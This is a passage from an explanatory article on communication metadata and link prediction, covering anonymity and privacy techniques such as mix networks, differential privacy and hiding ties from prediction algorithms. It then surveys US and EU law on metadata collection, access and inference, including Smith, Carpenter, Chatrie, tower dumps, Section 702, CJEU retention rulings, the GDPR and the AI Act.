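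Meta gave no substantive answer about the leak for 11 months, and Signal gave none. heise online's *WhatsApp and Signal* reports that the leak was still open in December 2025 and that a tool exploiting it on WhatsApp was public by then. WhatsApp has a setting that blocks messages from unknown accounts when there are too many, but it doesn't disclose the limit. Signal's developers recommended hiding one's phone number from search, which should keep out strangers but not an acquaintance who already has the username. Meta has since begun to fix the flaws that reveal a device's operating system, according to SecurityWeek's *Researcher Spotlights WhatsApp Metadata Leak as Meta Begins Rolling Out Fixes*.

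### Mix networks

Signal's design still lets one company see all the traffic. A mix network spreads delivery over several servers, called mixes, that hold messages back and send them on in a different order. The simplest mix waits until it has, say, 100 messages and then releases them all at once, so messages can be delayed for a long time when few people are writing.

*The Loopix Anonymity System* (2017) describes a faster design, on which the company Nym based its public network. A message travels as follows:

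1. Ann's phone picks a route through several layers of mixes and wraps the message in one layer of encryption for each.
2. Each mix removes a layer, finds the address of the next stop, and holds the message for a random time before passing it on.
3. A provider stores the message until Ben's phone collects it.

Phones and mixes also send dummy messages constantly. Some go to a destination that discards them, and others loop back to their sender. According to *Reliable and Private Anonymous Routing for Satellite Constellations* (2026), the loops also serve as an active defence, because if they stop coming back, something on the route is blocking or dropping traffic.

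The random delays follow an exponential distribution, which has a useful property: how long a message has already waited says nothing about when it will leave. An observer who sees one message come out can only guess which of those inside it was. If messages arrive at a rate λ and wait 1/μ seconds on average, the average number inside is:

$$k = \frac{\lambda}{\mu}$$

If a mix receives 100 messages a second and holds each for an average of one second, it contains about 100 messages at a time, so a guess about which outgoing message matches an incoming one is right about once in 100. Cutting the average wait to a tenth of a second leaves about ten messages in the mix. Getting back to 100 then takes ten times the traffic, from more users or more dummy messages. Three layers of mixes with an average wait of one second each delay a message by three seconds on average, which is fine for a chat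 but too long for a phone call.

Dummy packets use a lot of data. If a phone sends one two-kilobyte packet every second, it sends about 173 megabytes a day, even if its owner writes only 50 messages. If all of WhatsApp's 3.5 billion accounts did the same, each layer of mixes would have to handle seven terabytes a second. Sending one packet every ten seconds instead would cut both figures by 90%, but real messages would wait longer to be sent.

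Mixing alone doesn't protect regular contacts. Suppose Ann writes only to Ben. Whenever she sends a message, Ben is among the people who receive one soon afterwards, so an observer who watches long enough can pick him out. Oya, Troncoso and Pérez-González (2019) compared methods of this kind in *Meet the Family of Statistical Disclosure Attacks*, and Martiny and colleagues adapted the idea for Signal. Constant dummy traffic is the main defence, because Ann's traffic then looks the same whether or not she is writing, but it fails if she connects only when she has a message to send.

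*SoK on Performance Bounds in Anonymous Communication* (2020) found that Loopix, with suitable settings, is compatible with nearly all known theoretical limits on what anonymous communication systems can achieve. The exception is a very strict standard of sender secrecy. An observer could probably tell one person sending many messages from many people sending one each, because a single sender's messages come out more slowly. According to the review, this standard may be stricter than many uses require. The paper did not test whether Loopix's other protections work in practice.

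### Adding noise to a published network

A company or researcher who already holds a network may want to share it. Removing names does not protect people, as the phone records from Creţu and colleagues' study showed. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, offers a more exact promise. In its edge-level form, it requires that adding or removing any one tie should barely change what the public sees. A randomised method M satisfies it if, for any two networks G and G′ that differ by one tie and any set of results S:

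$$P[M(G) \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon} \cdot P[M(G') \in S]$$

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely when the data include Ann and Ben's tie as when they don't.

Publishing one number, such as the 530 ties among Enron's 151 managers in October 2001, requires only adding random noise with an average size of 1/ε. With ε = 1, the published figure would typically be off by about one, which hardly matters.

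Publishing the whole network is much harder. One method goes through every pair and reports the opposite of the truth with probability 1/(1 + e^ε). Applied to the same 11,325 pairs, it would give roughly:

| ε | Real ties kept | False ties added | Published ties that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 387 | 2,903 | 12% |
| 3 | 505 | 512 | 50% |
| 5 | 526 | 72 | 88% |

With ε = 1, most of the published ties are false. With ε = 5, the network is useful again, but a reader can be 88% sure of any tie in it, which leaves little privacy. The difficulty arises because few pairs of people have a tie. In a population of one million, ε = 5 would add about 3.3 billion false ties.

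Link prediction scores are also hard to release privately. In a group of 151 people, a new tie between Ann and Ben can change the common neighbours scores of up to 298 pairs by one each. Publishing all the scores with the simple noise method at ε = 1 would require noise with an average size of 298, when the highest possible score is 149. Better methods need less noise, but they still need more as the published data reveal more about individual pairs.

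The guarantee also covers only one tie at a time, so someone with 40 ties gets far weaker protection against being identified as well connected. It does not prevent link prediction either, because Ann and Ben's shared contacts may suggest a tie even if the record of their own tie has no effect on the result.

The alternative is to keep the records and answer questions about them. Exact answers aren't safe, since two averages from Viva Insights could reveal one employee's network, so the system adds noise to each answer. A smaller ε means more noise, and the ε values of all the answers count towards a limit. Ten counts with ε = 0.1 each would reach a limit of 1, and each count would be wrong by about ten on average, or 2% of Enron's 530 ties. That is accurate enough for most research, but the owner has to stop answering at the limit. The owner also keeps the full network, so a query system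 protects people from researchers and buyers but not from a court order or police with direct access.

### Hiding a tie by changing others

People can also try to mislead the prediction methods. In *Attack Tolerance of Link Prediction Algorithms*, Waniek, Zhou and colleagues (2018) studied how two people could conceal their relationship by changing their other ties. They proved that finding the best set of changes is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known that works for every network. But simple rules of thumb worked well on many networks and against many prediction methods.

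One way to hide a tie is to remove other ties that form triangles with it. Suppose Ann and Dan conceal their contact but share two others, Ben with four contacts and Carla with 100. Their Adamic-Adar score is 0.94. Dropping Carla would lower it only to 0.72, while dropping Ben would lower it to 0.22. The other way is to add ties that make innocent pairs look more suspicious. If Ann starts writing to Eve, then Ben and Eve share a contact, and their score rises relative to Ann and Dan's.

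Dropping a contact to hide a relationship takes a few clicks on a social network. It is much harder in phone or email records, because Ann has to stop calling Ben. The contact worth dropping is the one with few ties, who is more likely to be a close friend than a help desk. Ann also has to know roughly who is in touch with whom. A sudden silence between old friends might itself attract attention, and an analyst who has last year's records can use those instead.

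The method also assumes that the observer has no record of the hidden tie. If Ann has called Dan from her own phone, changing her other contacts is useless while the phone company still has a record of the call, which the law may require it to keep.

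## How law in the United States and the European Union treats communication metadata

A federal rule requires US phone companies to keep billing records of toll calls for 18 months, but most American law on metadata concerns when the government may obtain it. The EU's Court of Justice has focused on limiting how much metadata governments can make companies store. A law can regulate *collection* (creating or storing a record), *access* (an agency obtaining or searching it), or *inference* (drawing a conclusion from it). Link prediction is a form of inference, which has the fewest rules in both systems.

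### Phone numbers and the US Constitution

In 1976 a robber in Baltimore kept phoning his victim. Police suspected Michael Lee Smith and, without a warrant, asked the phone company to record the numbers he dialled from home. He called her, and the record helped to convict him. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) the Supreme Court held that this was not a search under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches and usually requires a warrant based on probable cause. The argument had three steps:

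1. The amendment protects only expectations of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.
2. Callers know that they pass the numbers they dial to the phone company, which can record them for its own business.
3. People who hand information to a third party take the risk that it will reach the police.

In Smith v. Maryland (1979), the US Supreme Court held that police did not need a warrant to record the phone numbers a person dialed, because the caller had voluntarily given them to the phone company. The principle that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to others is called the third-party doctrine. Justice Stewart dissented, arguing that a list of the numbers someone dials can reveal the most intimate details of that person's life.

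Congress added limited protection in 1986. A court must order a phone company to record metadata about future calls if investigators certify that the information is relevant to an investigation, and they don't have to show probable cause. Investigators can get records of past calls with a subpoena, which doesn't require probable cause either.

The Supreme Court began to limit the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). While investigating a series of robberies, police had obtained records of the cell towers that Timothy Carpenter's phone connected to, an average of 101 locations a day. The Court held that obtaining these records was a search. It reasoned that location records reveal far more than dialled numbers do, and that people don't really choose to share them, because a phone is indispensable and produces them automatically.

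In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court extended this in *Chatrie v. United States* to Google's Location History, which logged a phone's position about every two minutes. After a bank robbery in Virginia, police used a *geofence warrant*, an order for data on every phone inside a set area. Google supplied anonymous data on 19 people near the bank. Police looked more closely at nine of them and then obtained the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. The government argued that obtaining only two hours of data was not a search. The Court disagreed, because officers could choose any two hours from a complete record of users' movements. It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

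Neither decision overruled *Smith*. In both, the Court contrasted location data with phone numbers and bank records, so a list of whom someone called still has no constitutional protection. That contrast looks weaker now than in 1979. The Stanford researchers could usually identify a volunteer's partner from call counts alone, and few people could manage without a phone. Years of call records might well pass both of the Court's tests.

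*Chatrie* offers some support for this. Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that people do not share private information with third parties "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do", and calling and messaging are ordinary things to do. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, asked whether the majority meant to give the third-party doctrine "a quiet burial". Until the Court answers, lower courts have to follow *Smith* for dialled numbers. The status of WhatsApp's records of who messages whom is less clear, since these come from an app.

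These cases all concern access to records. In *Carpenter*, the Court rejected the argument that police do not conduct a search if they have to infer a person's location from the data, so what police could infer from records can be a reason to require a warrant. But once officers have lawfully obtained the records, the Fourth Amendment does little to restrict what they calculate from them.

### Cell tower dumps

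A *tower dump* is a carrier's list of every phone that connected to a mast during a set period. It shows who was in the same place, though not who contacted whom. The Kenyan prototype used this kind of evidence to suggest associates. According to *Signal Lost* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, investigators have routinely used tower dumps for more than a decade.

In February 2025, a federal magistrate judge in Mississippi refused four FBI applications for warrants to search cell tower data (*In re Four Applications for Search Warrants*, S.D. Miss. 2025). The FBI was investigating violent crimes around Jackson and had seven possible suspects. The magistrate's main objection, quoted in *Another Federal Judge Says Cell Tower Dumps Are Unconstitutional* (Cushing, 2026), was that the FBI had shown the data would probably include the culprits but had no probable cause to search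 the data of everybody else nearby. The magistrate compared the request to asking for "an entire haystack because it may contain a needle".

The FBI also offered to take only numbers that appeared at more than one scene. This filter is sensible, but it would still catch many people unconnected to the crimes. Suppose 200,000 phones are in use in a city and 5,000 of them connect to the mast near each of three crime scenes. If people moved around independently, about 370 phones would appear at two or more scenes by chance, including about three that would appear at all three. The real total would probably be higher, because people who live near one scene often pass the others.

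Miranda Du, a federal judge in Nevada, reached a similar conclusion about a tower dump in 2025. TechBriefly's *Federal judge rules police tower dumps violate Fourth Amendment* (2025) reports that she called the warrant a general warrant, the kind of open-ended authority the Fourth Amendment was written to prevent. But she let prosecutors use the evidence because the officers had acted in good faith and no court in the region had ruled on the question.

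On 5 August 2026 District Judge Carlton Reeves upheld the Mississippi refusals and held that no tower dump warrant can be constitutional. He relied on *Chatrie* and on a 2024 decision in which the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Mississippi, Louisiana and Texas, ruled against geofence warrants. The Justice Department appealed. On 30 November, the day its arguments were due, it asked the court to dismiss the appeal, saying only that it "has determined not to proceed", according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ abruptly waves white flag on mass spying tool* (2026).

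The ruling stands but does not bind other courts, and some judges elsewhere have approved tower dumps. The government avoided a probable defeat in the Fifth Circuit by withdrawing. Such a defeat would have bound federal courts in three states. In one Mississippi district, police therefore cannot get a list of phones near a crime scene even with a warrant, though they can still get a named person's call records with a subpoena.

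### What Congress changed in 2015

The NSA used *Smith*, a decision about one man's calls, to justify collecting records of almost everyone's calls. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that the programme was illegal because Congress had never authorised it, but did not decide whether it was constitutional. Basaaly Moalin, the San Diego man whom the programme helped to expose, challenged its constitutionality in his own appeal. In 2020 another appeals court agreed that the collection was illegal and suspected that it was also unconstitutional, but upheld his conviction because the phone records had not tainted the trial evidence.

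The USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015 left the records with the phone companies. It required the government to name a *specific selection term*, such as a person or a phone number, in each request, so an order could no longer cover all of a company's customers. To get call records on a continuing basis, the government also had to show the surveillance court reasonable suspicion that the term was linked to international terrorism. These orders lasted up to 180 days, and the government had to destroy records it judged to have no intelligence value.

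Congress let this power expire in March 2020, after the NSA had stopped using it. The ban on bulk orders also applies to national security letters, which let the FBI demand phone billing records in terrorism and espionage cases without a judge's approval. The FBI can still use these letters to get one person's list of contacts.

These limits cover collection and access. The two-hop rule also crudely limited inference, because it capped how far from a suspect an analyst could look. But the Act did not restrict what the NSA could calculate from the records within two hops, or require it to measure how often its conclusions were right.

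### Buying what an order would otherwise require

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars phone and internet companies from voluntarily giving customer records to a government agency. It lets them give records other than message content to anyone else. A data broker can therefore acquire records from a company and sell them to the government, even though the company could not have supplied them directly. The law does not cover many apps, because they do not provide communication services. Separate rules require phone companies to protect calling records, so brokers mostly trade in location and browsing data rather than lists of calls.

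Some of the data agencies buy is communication metadata. In January 2024 Senator Wyden published a letter in which the NSA's director confirmed that the agency bought *netflow* records, which show which computers connected to each other and when, including connections wholly inside the United States. The director said the agency did not buy location data from phones known to be in the country.

Government lawyers argue that *Carpenter* applies when the police force a company to hand over data, and that an agency may buy what any other customer can. They add that it would be strange to bar the FBI from seeing data that a foreign government can buy. Critics reply that the Court protected location records because of what they reveal, and that the records reveal just as much when sold. Neither *Carpenter* nor *Chatrie* involved a purchase, so the question remains open. The critics' reading fits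 the reasoning in *Chatrie* better, since people who did not truly share their movements with Google did not share them with a broker either.

In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 for the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have required a court order for government purchases of personal data from brokers. The Senate never voted on it, and the bill lapsed at the end of that Congress. In July 2026 Just Security still described this legal gap as open. Montana closed it for its own police in 2025, but a state can't bind federal agencies.

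### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies make American companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad, both content and metadata. The surveillance court approves the programme's rules once a year, but not individual targets. When a target writes to an American, the agencies collect that message too. The main dispute is whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the collection for Americans' communications. In April 2024 the House rejected a warrant requirement on a tied vote, 212 to 212, and Congress renewed the law for two years.

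The authority was next due to expire on 12 June 2026. A week earlier, a procedural vote in the Senate on renewing it failed when seven Republicans joined the Democrats, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reports that the House failed to pass a short extension on 11 June and members left for a recess.

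The practical effect of a lapse is disputed, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). The statute's transition rules let surveillance continue until the yearly approval the court has already given runs out. But companies might still refuse to cooperate, or challenge their orders, after the law expires.

Section 702 limits collection by requiring that targets be foreigners abroad, and limits access through rules on searches. The rule that comes closest to limiting inference requires that a search be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. That standard is hard to apply to a program that looks through all the data for patterns, which is part of Patel's concern about language models.

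### The Court of Justice and "precise conclusions"

After bombings in Madrid and London, the EU adopted a directive in 2006 that required phone and internet companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data for between six months and two years. Traffic data is the EU's term for most communication metadata. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice struck down the directive because such data, taken together, allow very precise conclusions about people's private lives, including their daily habits, movements and social relationships. The Court also found that the directive covered people with no connection to crime and didn't adequately limit who could see the data.

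In *Smith*, the American court asked whether callers had given the numbers away. The Court of Justice instead asked what somebody could work out from the data, which makes inference the reason for limiting collection. It has also held that retaining the data interferes with privacy even if nobody ever looks at it.

Several governments argued that the ruling applied only to the EU directive and not to their own laws. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the Court rejected this argument for Sweden and Britain. It held that EU law forbids general and indiscriminate retention to fight crime, and that metadata can be as sensitive as the content of messages. Police access must also be approved in advance by a court or an independent body. In a 2021 case from Estonia, the Court added that this holds however short the period the police ask about. Five years later, American prosecutors argued unsuccessfully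 in *Chatrie* that a short period should make a difference.

*La Quadrature du Net* (2020) brought the exceptions. Berthélémy and Lund (2026), in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention plans*, describe the Court as starting to give way to governments. Both work for groups that campaign against retention. Governments may still require the following:

| What companies keep | For which purpose | Main condition |
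|---|---|---|
| All traffic and location data | National security | A serious threat that is genuine and present or foreseeable |
| Data on selected people or places | Serious crime | Objective criteria and a time limit |
| Data they already hold, frozen by an order | Serious crime | A limited period |
| Internet addresses of the sources of connections | Serious crime | No longer than strictly necessary |
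| The same internet addresses | Any crime | Strict separation from all other data |
| Customers' identities | Any crime | None of comparable strictness |

The fifth row comes from the *HADOPI* case of 2024, about a French agency that pursues illegal downloading.

The exceptions have proved broad. Berthélémy and Lund report that France and Denmark have renewed their national-security retention so often that it is effectively permanent. They also say that the geographical criteria for Belgium's "targeted" retention cover nearly the whole country. Berthélémy and Lund are advocates, but they are not alone in criticizing permanent retention, since the Court's own adviser discusses the burden it places on companies.

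### The proposal to separate data instead

On 3 September 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the Court of Justice, gave an opinion in a case about Belgium's 2022 data retention law. The Court's press release, *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), summarises the opinion, which does not bind the judges. Szpunar proposed that governments could require general retention of traffic and location data if companies kept the categories in strictly separate stores and nobody could combine them. He argues that this would make it impossible to draw precise conclusions about people's private lives, so the interference would be less serious. He found that Belgium's law failed this test because it required no real separation and let companies decide some of what they kept and for how long.

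In effect, the proposal would allow collection and use technical means to prevent inference. A practical argument for it is that the present rules require companies to maintain several overlapping data stores, one for each purpose, and each is another target for thieves.

Keeping categories of data separate is a weak safeguard against link prediction, which needs only one category. The internet addresses that the Court considered in *HADOPI* reveal little on their own, but a list of who called whom reveals a good deal even without location data or names, as the Stanford researchers and Creţu and colleagues showed. Separation could work for call records only if it also split the records themselves, for example by storing the caller and the person called in different places, and then the police could hardly use them.

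The Commission also wants new legislation. In June 2025 it published a plan for police access to data that included a study of new retention rules. *В ЕС обеспокоились возможностью тотальной слежки* (2026), an article on the Russian news site Lenta.ru, reports that EU justice ministers had decided to develop such rules and that Jean-Paul Garraud, a French member of the European Parliament, had asked whether they would make mass surveillance possible. On 20 November Berthélémy and Lund were still describing the Commission's plans, so no EU law has replaced the directive annulled in 2014. The judgment in the Belgian case will largely determine what a new law can contain.

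### When European courts have limited the analysis itself

Part of *La Quadrature du Net* deals directly with inference. French law let the intelligence services run automated analysis on everybody's traffic data to look for signs of terrorism. The Court allowed this only during a serious threat to national security. It also required that the criteria be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, and that a person check each match before the state acts against anyone.

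In 2022 the Court applied similar conditions to the screening of airline passengers, and ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human review. The judges cited Commission figures for 2018 and 2019 showing that at least five out of six people flagged by the automated screening were found on human review to be wrong matches. That precision is about what one would expect when very few passengers are suspects. The Court responded by insisting on human review rather than forbidding the screening.

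The NSA needed reasonable suspicion about a number before searching phone records for it, but American law did not require anyone to show that chaining outward from that number, to its contacts and theirs, produced reliable leads.

### Whether a predicted tie is personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. If a score indicates that Ann probably knows Dan, it relates to both of them. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an examiner's comments on an exam script, the Court of Justice held that opinions and assessments can also be personal data. A predicted tie is therefore almost certainly personal data, even though it is a guess and even when it is wrong.

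The one contrary decision came in 2014, when the Court held that a legal analysis in an immigrant's file was not itself personal data, partly because the immigrant could not check its accuracy as one can check a fact. The case is a poor match for predicted relationships, because people can say whether they know someone.

If the tie is personal data, Ann has the right to ask a company what it has predicted about her and to demand that it correct errors, though it may have to withhold Dan's name to protect him. The company also needs a legal ground for making the prediction. These rights are hard to apply to link prediction at scale. A social network that scores every pair among a million people calculates 999,999 scores about Ann and discards nearly all of them at once, which leaves her little chance to contest them.

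Two later rulings strengthen her position. In 2022 the Court held that data that indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation, such as a spouse's name, get the extra protection for sensitive data. A program that identifies partners from dispersion or call counts may therefore produce sensitive data from non-sensitive records. In *SCHUFA* (2023) the Court decided that if a bank relies heavily on a credit score, the score can itself be an automated decision, which the GDPR restricts. The same reasoning could apply to a resignation forecast if managers largely follow it when choosing whom to promote.

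In its Digital Omnibus package of November 2025, the Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data so that information would not count as personal for an organisation that has no realistic means of identifying the person. A carrier could then share coded phone records more freely, because the recipient could say that it cannot name anyone. Creţu and colleagues' attack shows why this would be risky, since whether a recipient can identify people depends on what other records it can get. The text was still under negotiation in late September 2026, when Berjon, in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, advised the negotiators on which provisions to keep, improve or reconsider.

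The GDPR does not cover national security, and a separate directive covers the police. The directive requires police forces to distinguish, as far as possible, data based on facts from data based on personal assessments. A force that followed this rule would not record a predicted tie as an observed one, the mistake that could have led to a false flag in the Oversize example. The amount of data involved may soon grow. Statewatch's *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026) reports a plan to give the EU's police agency much wider access to personal data from current and possible investigations. Statewatch campaigns for civil liberties and opposes the plan.

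### What the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act of 2024 comes closest to regulating inference directly, because it covers systems based on their purpose, regardless of where the data came from. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover systems that help a human assess someone's involvement in a crime when objective, verifiable facts already link the person to it.

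The ban would probably apply to a program that rates everyone in a drug seller's phone records by their likelihood of dealing, using only their patterns of contact. If police had seen one of those people hand over a package, they could use the program to support their assessment of that person. A program that predicts only whether two people know each other does not forecast crime, so it appears to fall outside the ban, even if detectives draw their own conclusions from its predictions.

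Other police profiling counts as *high-risk*, so developers must test and document the system, keep logs and allow for human oversight. The same category covers systems that employers use to decide on promotion or dismissal, or to monitor and evaluate staff. A resignation forecast that influences promotions would therefore normally be high-risk, and the employer would have to tell the workforce before using it. The Act set these duties to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, because technical standards were late.

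The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not stop an intelligence agency from using any of the methods described here for those purposes. Its ban on emotion recognition at work covers only biometric data, such as faces and voices, and not the emotional language in managers' emails. The Act also covers only AI, meaning systems that infer how to produce their output, and excludes programs that only follow rules a person wrote. Adamic-Adar is a fixed formula, so a police force could probably avoid the Act by using it instead of a neural network. Evidence from the Enron emails and the covert networks suggests that this would often reduce accuracy only slightly.

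### Whether to regulate inference itself

Critics of the present rules argue that limits on collecting data do not address what can be inferred from data collected lawfully. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), the Oxford researchers Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued that European law gives people much less control over conclusions drawn about them than over the data they supply. They proposed requiring organisations to justify high-risk inferences in advance by showing that the data are relevant and the method is reliable, and allowing people to challenge the results.

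Horvát and colleagues' experiment with address books supports the critics, because a rule based on consent can't protect people when it was their friends who agreed to share the data. Deleting one's own records also does little if the prediction comes from other people's records.

Defenders of the present rules reply that drawing inferences is part of an investigator's job. A detective who notices that two suspects buy from the same wholesaler, and wonders whether they know each other, is reasoning the same way as a program that counts shared contacts. It would be odd to let the police hold the records but not analyze them. A ban on such analysis would also be hard to enforce, because a calculation on a laptop leaves no trace outside the agency. Hemisphere showed how easily investigators can hide an algorithm from defendants.

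The line would also be hard to draw. The legal scholar Orin Kerr made a related objection in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012). He argued that if many small, individually lawful observations can add up to a search, courts would have to decide how many are too many and which ones to count together, with no clear way to do it. The Supreme Court avoided part of that problem in *Chatrie* by refusing to set a number of hours. That approach would not work for inference, because every investigation involves some.

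The comparison with the detective is persuasive for a small case, such as the 17 predicted ties that Berlusconi and colleagues checked among people already in a police file. It is much less persuasive for a program that scores every pair in a population, because no detective could do that and most of the resulting flags would be false. A law can also define scale. It could, for example, require an independent check of a method's precision before an agency runs it on people who are not under suspicion, and exempt ordinary casework.

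A rule about what analysts may conclude is hard to enforce, but a rule about what they do with their conclusions is easier. If prosecutors had to disclose every algorithmic flag that contributed to a case, a defendant could ask for its error rate. Agencies might still conceal flags, as in Hemisphere, but courts could then punish them for it. Such a rule would not help people who never face trial, such as an employee who misses a promotion or a traveller who keeps getting searched. Stricter limits on collection may be the only protection that works for them, because nobody can score records that a company did not keep.
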